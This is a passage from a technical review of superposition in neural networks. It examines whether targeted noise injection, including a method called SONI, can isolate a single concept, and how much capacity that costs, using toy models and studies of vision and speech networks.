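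The reconstruction error measures what the network has lost. In the pentagon, when one feature is active at value 1, the network also outputs 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, giving a squared error of 0.19. After the isolation, the squared error is 0 for each of the three surviving features and 1 for each of the two missing ones. If all five are equally common, the average error has risen from 0.19 to 0.40.

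If a network represented four features as two opposed pairs and dropped the fifth, its average error would be 0.20, almost the same as the pentagon's. Elhage and colleagues saw networks learn this arrangement at moderate sparsity. Isolating one of the four features would then mean losing only one more, the other member of its pair.

These losses are large because the layer has only two dimensions, so reserving one for a concept takes up half of it. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, one concept would take up a much smaller share, but the layer would still lose room for more than one feature, because each dimension had been carrying several.

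### Noise everywhere and noise in one direction

Noise also has a cost of its own, because it limits how much information a layer can carry. By a standard result of information theory, a dimension with Gaussian noise can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + SNR)

bits, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise.

A layer with 20 dimensions and an SNR of 15 in each can carry up to 40 bits, because each dimension carries up to ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits. Noise with five times the variance lowers the SNR to 3 and the limit to 1 bit per dimension. If all 20 dimensions have this stronger noise, the total falls to 20 bits. Dropping half the neurons would have the same effect under the dropout formula C(1 − D). If only one dimension has the stronger noise, the total falls from 40 bits to 39. Even if noise removed all the information in that dimension,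 the layer could still carry up to 38 bits.

The network can recover little of the lost bit by moving signal variance from the noisy dimension to the quieter ones. If the total variance stays the same, the best division recovers about 0.02 bits. As before, the network can also make the whole signal stronger if nothing limits the size of the activations.

A simpler count gives the same comparison. If each of m coordinates lies between −R and R, and the next layer can only distinguish values at least δ apart, Shi and colleagues give a limit of m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. With R = 1 and δ = 2/3, each coordinate has four distinguishable values, or 2 bits. With δ = 2, it has two, or 1 bit. Raising δ from 2/3 to 2 for all 20 coordinates lowers the limit from 40 bits to 20, while raising it for only one lowers the limit to 39.

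Both formulas give an upper limit on the information the whole layer can carry, however the network encodes it. They don't show which features survive, and a network with simple readouts may carry much less than the limits allow. Targeted noise reduces the layer's total capacity only slightly because it damages just what the layer stores in one direction, but that may be the concept developers want to isolate.

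### Which features lose capacity

A training method that isolates one concept leaves the network to divide the remaining capacity among the other features. Scherlis and colleagues worked out that, in the optimal division, a small increase in capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if the benefit of the same increase would exceed this amount even when the feature already had a whole dimension, and it gets no capacity if the benefit would be smaller than this amount even when the feature had none.

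They derived exact shares for a small model whose task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ_i β_i x_i², where β_i is the importance of feature i. The result depends on the kurtosis κ of the features, which is high when features are usually zero but occasionally large. For κ above 3,

C_i = (κ − 1)/(κ − 3) · β_i/λ − 2/(κ − 3)

Any value below 0 becomes 0, any value above 1 becomes 1, and λ is whatever number makes the shares add up to the width.

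Suppose a network has two dimensions for five features, four with importance 1 and one with importance 0.4. Let κ be 11, the kurtosis of a feature that is 0 on ten inputs in eleven and otherwise equals +a or −a with equal probability. The formula gives the four important features shares of 0.49 each and the fifth a share of 0.05. If one of the important features gets a whole dimension to itself, the other three fall to 0.33 each and the fifth falls to 0. Features of low importance are lost first because they were already close to not being worth storing.

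A feature can also get its own dimension if it is important enough. In this model, if all the other features have importance 1, a feature gets a full dimension whenever its importance is at least (n − 1)/(m − 1), whatever the kurtosis. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is 99/19, or about 5.2. Giving a safety-relevant concept more weight in training might therefore be an alternative to adding noise. But the threshold doesn't carry over to every model. When Scherlis and colleagues put six features into three dimensions in the ReLU toy model, some features stayed in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others.

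The two models also differ in how many features lose capacity when one is isolated. Scherlis and colleagues prove that whenever a layer uses all of its capacity, its features fall into blocks. Features interfere only with others in their own block, and their shares of capacity in each block add up to a whole number. The ReLU model often forms small blocks, such as opposed pairs and pentagons. If the other blocks stay as they are, isolating a feature takes capacity only from the few features in its own block. The weighted-sum model puts all its partly represented features into one large block, so isolating one takes a little capacity from each of the others.

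How much capacity a feature gets depends on its frequency as well as its importance. In Guo and colleagues' study of partial and full representation, more frequent features took up more of the hidden dimensions and received less interference. Narrow layers tend to leave out rare features, so if a layer is just wide enough for all its features, giving a few dimensions to isolated concepts could cause it to lose rare features.

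#### Features that occur together

Features that often occur with the isolated concept can also be represented less accurately, even if they are important. Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the layer has one dimension for both. If both features have a weight of 0.71 on that dimension, each readout returns the average of the two values, and the total squared error is 0.2. If the dimension represents only the first feature, the error for the second is 1. If the features were uncorrelated, the total error would be 1 in both cases, so sharing the dimension helps here only because they are correlated.

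Networks do use such correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, networks that compressed lists of the words in passages of internet text placed words with related meanings close together, and the overlap between them helped the readouts more than it harmed them. This arrangement was more common in models trained with weight decay. Isotropic noise can act like weight decay, so it might also push related concepts closer together, though the study did not test noise.

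The bound on total overlap includes both helpful and harmful overlap, so a high total need not mean poor reconstruction. But overlap that helps on typical inputs can cause errors on unusual ones. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can benefit from having similar directions until someone writes about Christmas in July. If deception usually occurred with secrecy, a shared direction would help the network recognize both in ordinary text, but it would also make a deception probe react to someone planning a surprise party. Separating the two would remove that error, but the network would lose some of the help each feature gives the other.

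### Reading many features at once

So far, the cost has been that of isolating a few chosen concepts. Making every feature readable at once is much more expensive. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for fixed linear readouts to recover all n features to within an error ε. The readouts had to work for every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. A width of order

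k² log(n)/ε²

is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) · log(n/k) is necessary when ε is fixed. The required width therefore grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once.

The sufficient width is calculated for the worst case, in which the interference from all k active features adds up. The total stays below ε if each overlap is below ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions have overlaps of about 1/√m, and a logarithmic factor accounts for the largest overlap among all the pairs. A width proportional to k² therefore keeps even the largest overlap below ε/k. With a million features, ten active at once and an error of 0.5, the construction needs about 22,000 dimensions. Doubling the number of active features to twenty raises this to about 88,000. Squaring the total number of features, to a trillion, only doubles the width.

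Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better. They show that if a layer is too narrow, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. This produces so many such pairs that one readout picks up that much interference from each of at least 2k features. At least k of these features shift the reading in the same direction, so an input with those k active causes an error above ε. The proof also covers readouts that differ from the feature directions. A similar limit applies to features that are either present or absent, even if each readout has an offset and a ReLU.

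More elaborate decoders need less width. If a decoder can search for the sparsest set of features that explains the whole activation vector, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough. But linear probes and single layers of the network don't do this search.

The near-quadratic cost also comes from demanding success on every allowed input. Vompa proves a weaker guarantee for random feature directions and any fixed set of k active features. All the readings are accurate to within ε, except with probability δ, if

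m ≥ 2k ln(2n/δ) / ((1 − α)²ε²)

Here α is the part of the error tolerance set aside for noise. In the example with ten active features out of a million, a 1% failure rate and no noise, the formula gives about 1,500 dimensions instead of 22,000. Doubling the number of active features to twenty only doubles the required width. Noise that is present while the readouts operate leaves less room for interference, so setting aside half of the tolerance for it quadruples the width from about 1,500 to about 6,100.

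Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find the same gap in the ReLU toy model when features are either present or absent. With n features in m dimensions, the model can identify up to the order of m/log n active features if they are chosen at random and the directions are well arranged, but only about √m if it must succeed on every combination. For a million features and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 300 active features compared with 64, ignoring constant factors.

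A guarantee of average accuracy may be enough for studying a model, but a safety monitor can face an adversary who looks for the rare combinations of features that cause errors. Preventing these errors for every feature takes the near-quadratic width, whereas protecting a single chosen concept takes one dimension if the other features can be kept out of it.

### From width to loss

The reconstruction results suggest how the network's overall error might change when isolated concepts take up part of the layer. In the toy model, Guo and colleagues found that above the critical width, the error comes from interference and is inversely proportional to the width, m. By their approximate formula, with 10,000 features and about 50 active at once, a stored feature's error is about 13% of the error from leaving it out when the width is 1,000, and 26% when the width is 500.

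If isolating q concepts has the same effect as narrowing the shared space from m to m − q dimensions, it multiplies the interference error by m/(m − q). Isolating ten concepts in a layer of 1,000 dimensions would then increase the error by about 1%. The geometric bound grows by the same factor.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connect this relationship to real language models. They first controlled superposition in the toy model with weight decay, and stronger decay left fewer features represented. When the model represented all its features in superposition, its loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. Overlaps were close to the theoretical minimum for frequent features and larger for rare ones. When the model represented only the most frequent features, the loss depended on how common the missing ones were. For models of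 the same width, more superposition meant lower loss. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition to make language models more efficient, but someone who wants well-separated concepts would want less of it.

They then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and used the matrix that turns the final hidden vector into predictions as the list of feature directions. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, the remaining loss fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the −1 of the toy model.

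This evidence about task loss is indirect. The models differed in depth as well as width, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in the layers also contributes to the loss. Their features are tokens in the output matrix, which may behave differently from concepts like deception in the middle of a network. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements do not identify what causes the loss to fall throughout the network. Most importantly, the study compares whole models of different widths and doesn't isolate a concept in any of them, so the 1% estimate for the toy model can't simply be applied to a language model's loss.

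Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, varied width more directly. They trained narrower "student" models with the same number of layers to imitate Pythia-410M, a small language model with 1,024 dimensions. A sparse autoencoder found about 28,700 features in a middle layer of the original. Their theory predicts, based on how rarely these features were active, that each dimension has room for about 27 of them. A student with 128 dimensions would then keep about 3,400 of the 28,700. By the same formula, giving one concept a whole dimension would displace about 26 others.

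The mismatch between the students' predictions and the original's rose from 0.59 to 1.32 nats (a unit of information) per token as the width fell from 1,024 to 128. Width accounts for only part of the mismatch, since it was already 0.59 in the student as wide as the original. The accuracy of linear probes for six broad properties, such as whether a text was in French or about sport, changed by only about 1.3 percentage points on average at the smallest width. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.1% for sport and rose from 84.0% to 86.9% for computer code.

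Sarkar and Deka's explanation is that hundreds of features support each broad property, so enough survive, and the loss comes from thousands of fine-grained features that each matter very little. They inferred the number of lost features from the theory and did not check which ones were missing. The probes also used activations averaged over whole passages, where a topic or language is easy to recognize. Deception might be harder to preserve, because it can depend on the difference between what a speaker believes and says, which may leave few traces in the topic or vocabulary.

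## Can noise aimed at one direction isolate one concept?

Noise aimed at one direction can isolate one concept in the toy model of superposition, provided that the noise does not affect that concept and that few inputs contain more than one feature. Both conditions are hard to meet in a language model. Another problem is that the noise penalises anything that reads from the direction, while a probe on that direction picks up interference from anything that writes to it. A single penalty covers both in the toy model, which uses the same vectors for reading and writing. Most real networks use different vectors, so penalising reading may not reduce the interference.

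### What targeted noise penalises in the toy model

Let feature t be the target and let u = w_t/‖w_t‖ be its direction, scaled to length 1. With linear readouts, noise of variance s² along u adds s² Σ_j (v_j·u)² to the loss, by the general formula derived earlier. In the toy model every readout direction v_j is also the feature direction w_j. If the target has length 1, the added loss is therefore

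s² Σ_j (w_j·u)² = s²/C_t

because the sum is the denominator of the target's capacity share C_t. (For a target of length ℓ, the right-hand side is s²ℓ²/C_t.) While the target keeps its length, anything that lowers this penalty raises C_t. The penalty is lowest, at s², when the target has a dimension to itself.

However, the penalty does not preserve the target's length. In the pentagon, the target contributes 1 to the sum of 2.5. Plain targeted noise pulls each feature's component along u towards zero with a force proportional to that component, so it acts most strongly on the target, the feature it is supposed to protect. The relative force is 1 for the target, 0.81 for each of the two features at 144° to it, and 0.31 for each of the two at 72°.

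The noise also keeps shrinking the target feature after the other features have moved away. According to the earlier calculation for a feature with its own dimension, the linear version of the model stops representing the target once the noise variance reaches twice the target's variance.

### How SONI spares its target

SONI, short for Selective Orthogonalisation via Noise Injection, is a fine-tuning method that tries to avoid this damage by varying the strength of the noise from input to input. It replaces the hidden vector h with

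h′ = h + σ f(c) z u

where z is a fresh random number, σ sets the overall strength, and c is the cosine of the angle between h and u. The function f determines how much of the noise each input receives. It is zero when h is at right angles to the target, and rises in a straight line as h turns towards the target or away from it. It reaches its maximum when h points almost exactly along u, and again when h points the opposite way. In a narrow zone around perfect alignment with the target, it is zero.

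The developers wanted strong noise for vectors pointing opposite to the target because two features in an opposed pair lie on the same line, so erasing one also disturbs the other. They set the noise to zero at perfect alignment so that the target itself would receive none.

When exactly one feature is active, h points along that feature's direction, and c is the feature's cosine with the target. In the pentagon, an input that contains only the target gets no noise, an input that contains only a feature at 72° from the target gets noise of strength 0.31σ, and an input that contains only a feature at 144° gets 0.81σ.

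Under the same assumption, the added loss has a simple form. Let T = 1/C_t − 1, which is the sum of the squared overlaps between the target and the other features when all have length 1. If the n features are equally common, the variance of the noise averages σ²T/n, and the linear readouts together pick up 1 + T times as much. The added loss per input is

σ² T(1 + T)/n

which is 0.75σ² for the pentagon. It falls to zero when the target is orthogonal to every other feature, whereas the penalty from plain targeted noise never falls below s² for a target of full length.

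The ReLU gives the target some extra protection. When a feature at 144° is active at full strength, the target's readout is −0.81, and moderate noise cannot raise it above zero. Most of the disturbance reaches the output through the active feature's readout, which is the one that should change.

### What SONI achieved in toy models

The developers first trained the toy model without noise until its loss stopped falling and each feature had a length near 1 or 0. They then chose a target feature that overlapped heavily with others and continued training with the noise added and the same loss function. They took u from the target's column of W, but using the difference between average activations with and without the feature worked equally well.

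During fine-tuning, they tracked the largest cosine between the target and any other learned feature, the sum of the squared cosines, and the training and test errors. They also recorded the target's length and the cosine between its current and original directions to check that it had not collapsed or changed direction.

With five features in two dimensions, the target ended up at right angles to all the remaining features, but two of the other four disappeared, as the earlier pentagon calculation predicts.

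The method also made the target nearly orthogonal to other features in models with 20, 400 and 1,600 features. The same noise settings worked at all three sizes, with fine-tuning at half the original learning rate for half as many steps. The task gets easier as models grow, since directions in a high-dimensional space are already close to orthogonal and, as the developers note, fine-tuning needs to change less.

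As the noise strength σ increased, the largest cosine fell, stayed low over a wide range and then rose again, while the test error steadily rose and the target steadily shortened. The developers therefore chose the smallest σ in that low range. They had also allowed for a noise-free zone around right angles to stop features from oscillating there. They removed it after finding that narrowing it lowered the largest cosine without shortening the target.

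These measurements make the method look somewhat better than it is. The largest cosine includes only features above a minimum length, so it improves when a neighbouring feature disappears as well as when one rotates away. Fine-tuning increased the error only slightly, but the features are sparse, so each is absent from most inputs and the average error can stay low even after the model has lost several. Counting the surviving features at each size would show how much of the improvement came from rotation. So would comparing the method with plain targeted noise and with further training without noise.

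### Why it fails when features occur together

SONI stopped working when inputs had more than about one active feature on average. The target then shrank towards zero, and the largest cosine rose again.

Suppose that each of n features is active independently with probability a/n, so that a features are active on average. When the target is active, the probability that at least one other feature is active too is

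1 − (1 − a/n)^(n−1) ≈ 1 − e^(−a)

When the target is present, the chance that another feature is also present hardly depends on the size of the model. At a = 1, it is 59% for 5 features, 62% for 20 and 63% for 1,600. It rises with a, from about 10% at a = 0.1 to 95% at a = 3. So by the time the method starts to fail, most inputs that contain the target also contain another feature.

Other features that are active alongside the target affect the noise, because the noise depends on the direction of the whole vector h, which then no longer points along any single feature. Suppose the target is already orthogonal to another feature w_o, and both are active at 1. Then h = u + w_o, which is at 45° to the target, and the noise has a strength of 0.71σ. SONI is meant to produce this orthogonal arrangement, yet it still adds noise. Only the target is read from u, so the noise degrades only the target.

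Training can reduce this damage by shortening the target. If the target has length ℓ and the other feature has length 1, the noise adds σ²ℓ⁴/(1 + ℓ²) to the squared error. That is 0.5σ² when ℓ = 1 but only 0.05σ² when ℓ = 0.5. A shorter target picks up less of the noise and also turns h away from u, which weakens the noise.

When many features are active at once, the noise has the opposite of its intended effect. With 50 equally strong, orthogonal features active, including the target, the cosine between h and u is 1/√50, or about 0.14. If the target is absent and the active features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.016. In this example, the noise is about nine times as strong on inputs that contain the target as on inputs that don't.

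The failure did not appear in small models. With five features and one active feature per input, each feature is active 20% of the time. When features are that common, the model packs them less tightly, so there is less superposition for the method to undo. The larger models are the better guide to what would happen at scale.

A sentence in ordinary text can contain features for its grammar, its subject, its tone and several named people at once. SONI's developers say that further research must determine whether this kind of co-activation caused the failure. By the calculation above, the noise would spare the target only if everything else in h were small in comparison, which is unlikely for most concepts in a language model.

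A possible fix is to switch off the noise whenever the target is active, whatever else the input contains. This would stop the noise from blurring the target on those inputs, but it requires knowing when the target is active. For deception, that means having reliable labels or an accurate probe, and the separation was supposed to provide such a probe.

### Is the force purely rotational?

SONI's developers argue that their noise applies a "purely rotational force", which turns features away from the target without changing their lengths. If that were true, the method could not make the model drop features. Their proof is correct for one part of the gradient but omits the rest.

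Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the noisy vector h′. The original vector h affects h′ in two ways: directly, and through the strength of the noise. The chain rule gives

gradient with respect to h = g + σ z f′(c)(u·g)∇c

where f′ is the slope of f and ∇c = (u − c h/‖h‖)/‖h‖ is the gradient of the cosine. Stretching h doesn't change its angle with u, so h·∇c = 0, and the second term is always at right angles to h. This is what the proof establishes.

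The first term, g, is the ordinary training signal evaluated at the noisy vector, and it can lengthen or shorten h. If the ReLU is ignored, the noise doesn't change the average of g, so this omission is fairly harmless. A more serious one is that the toy model also uses W to read the features out. Noise changes the gradient of each readout as well, and with linear readouts it adds an average of

2σ² f(c)² (w_k·u) u

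to the gradient for feature k. Gradient descent moves against this term, which reduces the feature's component along u and leaves the rest of its vector alone. For a feature at 72° to the target, this is mostly a rotation. For a feature at 144°, the part of the pull that shortens the feature is larger than the part that turns it, at 0.81 against 0.59.

Exactly opposed features are the worst case. The noise function reaches full strength for them because they are so undesirable, but it has no tendency to turn them. If h points directly away from the target, then c = −1 and ∇c = 0, so the rotational term vanishes. The pull on the readout then lies along the feature's own line, so the noise can only shorten the feature unless some other part of the training signal moves it off that line first.

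The proof also needs each input to contain a single feature. The second term is orthogonal to h, so it is guaranteed to be orthogonal to a feature only when h points along that feature. In the example with h = u + w_o, the update to both active features is proportional to w_o − u. It shortens the target and tilts it towards w_o, while lengthening w_o and tilting it away from u. The developers report both effects on the target, shrinkage and movement, when features occur together.

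The experimental results are consistent with this. Two features in the smallest model collapsed, and the target got shorter as the noise increased, even at low co-activation. The noise both rotates and shrinks features, and which effect is stronger depends on the angles and on how many features are active.

### Networks that read and write in different directions

When reading and writing directions differ, the target and another feature j can interfere in two ways. The target can leak into j's readout by v_j·w_t, which causes side effects when steering the target. Feature j can also leak into the target's readout by v_t·w_j, which causes false alarms in a detector for the target.

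Noise along u penalises Σ_i (v_i·u)², which contains readout directions but no feature directions. It therefore discourages other readouts from responding to the target, and does nothing directly about the features that write along u. A probe on u measures

u·h = Σ_j x_j (u·w_j)

which depends only on the feature directions. If those directions don't change, the probe receives the same interference after noise training as before.

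In the earlier cat and happy example, noise along w_cat affects only the cat readout and adds the same s² to the loss whether the two feature directions are 10°, 45° or 90° apart. The noise therefore doesn't push the angle to change during training, and a probe along w_cat still reads 0.71 when someone is happy and no cat is present.

When a layer has more features than dimensions, the readouts can't all cancel the target perfectly, so the noise can turn other readouts further away from w_t, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. Adding or removing w_t could then have fewer side effects on what the next layer reads. Targeted noise may therefore be more useful for steering and erasure than for detection.

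Shi and colleagues show that changing the readouts alone can reduce error, without any change in the geometry of the features. When n uncorrelated features of equal variance are spread evenly over a noiseless layer with m dimensions, the best separate linear readouts have a total error n/m times smaller than readouts that reuse the feature directions. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the error is five times smaller. A network that can adjust its readouts is therefore under less pressure to rearrange its features.

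#### Which direction should carry the noise?

If reading and writing directions differ, a developer also has to decide which one to target. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) estimates both directions for each concept in image networks. It uses the reading direction to locate the concept in an image, and perturbs the writing direction to test how the network's prediction depends on the concept.

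A linear probe finds a reading direction, and adding noise along that direction can be counterproductive. In the cat and happy example, noise along the probe's direction, (0.71, −0.71), adds 2s² to the error of the cat readout and s² to the error of the happy readout. Noise along w_cat would not affect the happy readout. Noise along the probe's direction would therefore make training adjust the happy readout, even though it was already free of interference from cats.

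The direction a linear probe finds for a feature can be far from the direction along which the network writes it, even when the layer has more dimensions than there are features. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a small network with seven independent input features and a 32-dimensional hidden layer. For one feature, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.27 to 0.52, or angles of about 59° to 74°. When they projected out the probe direction, another linear probe could still recover the feature perfectly.

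Fel and colleagues recommend using the difference between average activations with and without the concept. If the concept is present in half of the examples and varies independently of everything else, this difference points along the writing direction, no matter how the rest of the activations vary. It would be hard to collect examples in which deception varies independently of everything else.

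### When joint training moves the feature directions

The penalty from plain noise doesn't contain the feature directions, but it can still change them indirectly. The noise alters the readouts, which causes errors on the task, and training corrects those errors partly by changing what the earlier layers write.

Noise aimed at one direction doesn't necessarily separate concepts. In the cat and happy example, the noise first weakens the part of the cat readout that lies along u. The reading for a cat becomes slightly too low, and happiness starts to lower the cat reading too. Training corrects this by moving both feature directions along v_cat, with w_happy moving 0.71 times as far as w_cat. To a first approximation, both turn by the same angle, so they stay 45° apart.

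Over a longer period, the network's easiest response is to lengthen the target's vector and shorten its readout, which it can do without changing any angle. The same response also makes isotropic noise ineffective. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* proves that training tends to do this in a simple network with one input signal. When nothing limits the weights, the input weights keep growing and the output weights keep shrinking.

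#### Small weights and limits on length

The outcome is different if training starts from very small weights. In the same recurrent network, the components of the input and output weights along a noisy direction grow more slowly than those along a quiet one. With the network's two time constants set to 1 and no weight penalty, the components grow at a rate of 0.5 along a direction without noise and 0.31 along one with noise of variance 1. After ten units of training time, the quiet component has grown about 148-fold and the noisy one about 22-fold. The input, recurrent and output weights all end up aligned with the quietest directions.

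So joint training does move the feature directions in this case, but away from the noise. Nothing keeps the target on u. If engineers added noise along a chosen direction from the start of training, the network would tend to leave that direction nearly empty and store the concept somewhere else, where it might overlap with other features as before.

Fel and colleagues observed a related drift in an image model when they penalised its reliance on a fixed direction. The model began to represent the concept along a new direction that the penalty did not affect. They therefore re-estimated the direction every 100 training steps. Noise training would probably need similar updates, unless the noise left the target undisturbed in its current position, as SONI's does.

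Weight decay limits how much a network can lengthen its vectors, but it doesn't tell the network which feature should occupy the noisy direction. Take a layer with two dimensions and two uncorrelated features of equal variance. Penalise the squared lengths of the feature and readout directions with weight κ, and add noise of variance 3κ along u. Among arrangements with perfect linear readouts, the best ones all satisfy

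Σ_j (w_j·u)² = √(1 + 3κ/κ) = 2

and have a corresponding sum of 1 in the other dimension. One of them places the target alone on u, with a squared length of 2, and the other feature at right angles to it. Another uses the directions (1, 0.71) and (−1, 0.71), which are about 109° apart. Both have exactly the same loss.

The tie occurs because the penalty depends only on the total amount written along u, not on how many features contribute to it. Sparse features and a ReLU can break the tie, but the result isn't guaranteed to favour isolating the target.

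#### Noise that depends on the activations

SONI's noise has an advantage over plain noise in networks with separate readouts. Its added loss is

σ² · (average of f(c)²) · Σ_i (v_i·u)²

and c depends on the hidden vector, so the feature directions enter the penalty. The sum over readouts can't reach zero, because the network must still read the target from somewhere along u. The only other way to remove the penalty is to make f(c) zero on every input. If one feature is active at a time, this means turning every other feature until it is orthogonal to the target or, less usefully, aligned with it.

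According to the formula, SONI could therefore reduce false alarms from a probe on u even where plain targeted noise would not. The experiments did not test this prediction, because they used only models that read and write in the same directions. Even if it holds, the problem with co-activation would remain.

Fel and colleagues describe the same distinction for penalties on how strongly a network's output reacts to a concept. If the layers above use ReLUs, a penalty on the slope of the output along u doesn't train the layers that produce the activations. A penalty that also includes the activation's own component along u does train them, but they can then satisfy it by no longer representing the concept, as happened in one image model.

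Fixing the readouts can also make the feature directions move. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) analyses attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which words exchange information. In the paper, a head's reading weights stay fixed and already match one pair of features. If training directly penalises interference and a second pair is free to change, the second pair becomes orthogonal to the first. Noise along u does not add this penalty by itself.

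#### A test in an image model

Fel and colleagues also tried a noise-based penalty in a full-sized image model, DINOv2, with all layers trainable. They trained it to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the 2,066 training pictures, every land bird appeared against land and every water bird against water, so the model could tell them apart by background alone. They estimated a background direction from pictures of the same birds against both backgrounds. During training, they penalised the squared change in the classifier's output caused by adding random noise along that direction. For squared error and a linear readout on fixed activations, this penalty has the same effect as training with the noise itself.

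When applied at the last layer, this penalty and several others all raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. After training with the noise penalty, the original background direction still distinguished land from water almost perfectly. The classifier had stopped relying on the background, but the network still represented it along that direction.

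This fits the prediction that noise along a direction mainly changes what reads from it. The background was already easy to detect before training, so the test could not show whether the noise made a confused probe more accurate. It also did not measure how strongly the birds' features wrote along the background direction. This overlap would have to fall for the concept to be isolated.

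## What has training noise done to representations in real vision and language models?

In real vision and language models, training noise has mostly made networks less sensitive to small disturbances. There is little evidence that it has separated concepts, partly because few researchers have looked. Most studies measured accuracy, resistance to attacks, or how often a model gives harmful answers. A few also measured the geometry of representations, and their results depend heavily on whether the noise was random and whether it was still on during the measurement.

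### How noise changes the clouds that classes form

Each picture of a dog produces a slightly different point in activation space, and many pictures produce a cloud. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, studied these clouds using manifold capacity, which measures how easily a linear classifier can separate them. If P clouds in a layer with N dimensions are divided at random into two groups, a flat boundary can almost always separate the groups when P is small. Manifold capacity is the largest P for which this works, divided by N. In a layer with 5,000 dimensions, a capacity of 0.1 means a linear classifier can separate 500 clouds. If every cloud shrinks to a single point, the capacity reaches its maximum of 2, or 10,000 points in the same layer.

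Capacity falls when the clouds get wider and when their centres point in more similar directions. Of the two, the similarity of the centres more closely resembles overlap between feature directions, although a class of images need not correspond to a single feature.

In one experiment, Dapello and colleagues replaced the first layer of a small image classifier with fixed filters that imitate the visual cortex, and added Gaussian noise to the filters' output. They trained networks at several noise levels and left the noise on after training. Networks with more noise had wider clouds of activations with lower capacity, both for a whole class and for a single image run repeatedly with fresh noise.

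This result is weak evidence about what networks learn from noise, because the measurements come from the output of the fixed filters, immediately after the noise, and training cannot change those filters. The added noise itself widens the clouds there. A similar caution applies to Yadav (2026), who reports in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* that injecting noise degraded the geometry of image classifiers and lowered their accuracy. Yadav used the noise to damage representations and see whether accuracy depended on them.

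The wider clouds protected the networks against weak attacks. With noise on, the clouds for the clean and attacked versions of an image overlapped, often so much that a linear classifier could not tell them apart, so later layers received much the same input from both. Stronger noise hid stronger attacks but also made different classes overlap, which reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

Speech networks in the same study give better evidence about learning. They had to identify which of 793 words occurred in the middle of a two-second clip. Dapello and colleagues added noise to a simulation of the ear's output during training, then switched it off and measured the clouds produced by slightly perturbed versions of the same clip. The clouds had much the same geometry as in a network trained against attacks. With the noise back on, their capacity in late layers was much lower. Even with the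 noise off, the network trained with noise resisted attacks better than an ordinary one, so training must have changed the later layers.

This is roughly what we would expect from the Jacobian penalty, which penalises strong reactions to small changes in the input. But a compact cloud around one clip does not mean that different words have moved apart. The study compared classes under attack. In both image and speech networks, attacks widened the class clouds and turned their centres towards one another, and these changes were smaller in the more robust networks.

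### Input noise and the boundary between two classes

In a much smaller network, researchers can see how noise reshapes the whole representation. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) gave a network two angles, each as a point on a circle, so the possible inputs form a torus. A boundary divides each circle into an upper and a lower half, and the network must compute XOR, answering 1 if exactly one of the angles is in its upper half and 0 otherwise.

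Without noise, the hidden layer stretched the torus near the class boundaries and compressed it elsewhere. Even nearby angles on opposite sides of a boundary therefore produced very different activations, while angles well inside the same half produced similar ones. The surface also curved sharply near the middle of each class, where the network had folded the circles flat.

Brandon and colleagues then added random errors to the angles during training and tested the network on clean inputs. With more noise, the network stretched the space near the boundaries less, and its outputs changed more gradually from 0 to 1. The curvature near the class centres fell and became negative once the noise was strong enough.

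The softer boundary was the correct response to the noise. Suppose the network receives an angle 0.1 radians above a boundary, and the other angle is far from any boundary. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the true angle has about an 84% chance of being above the boundary. If the standard deviation is 0.5 radians, the chance is only 58%. The trained networks' outputs closely matched such probabilities.

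This result is discouraging for someone who wants distinct concepts, because noise made the network separate borderline cases less sharply. But it doesn't settle whether noise reduces interference. Brandon and colleagues report how noise changed the hidden layer's response to one of the angles, but not whether the responses to the two angles became more orthogonal.

### Noise that is stronger in chosen directions

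The noise in these experiments had no preferred direction within the layer or input it disturbed. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested noise that was stronger in some directions than in others. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing. They modified the pictures, for instance by blurring or attacking them, and recorded how the activations in the second layer changed. The covariance of these changes shows which directions the modification affects most. They added Gaussian noise with the same covariance to the second layer, froze that layer and everything before it, and retrained the later layers on unmodified pictures.

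To isolate the effect of direction, they compared types of noise that had the same total variance but different structures. The table shows accuracy on pictures with the kind of modification used to shape the noise.

| Noise during retraining | Accuracy under a strong attack | Accuracy with motion blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30% |
| Equal on all neurons | 24% | 29% |
| Different strength on each neuron, uncorrelated | 34% | 29% |
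| Full covariance | 55% | 64% |

For motion blur, only noise with the right correlations between neurons helped. Noise shaped by one attack also protected against other attacks, but noise shaped by one natural modification, such as blur, gave little or no protection against most other natural modifications. Stronger noise reduced accuracy on unmodified pictures.

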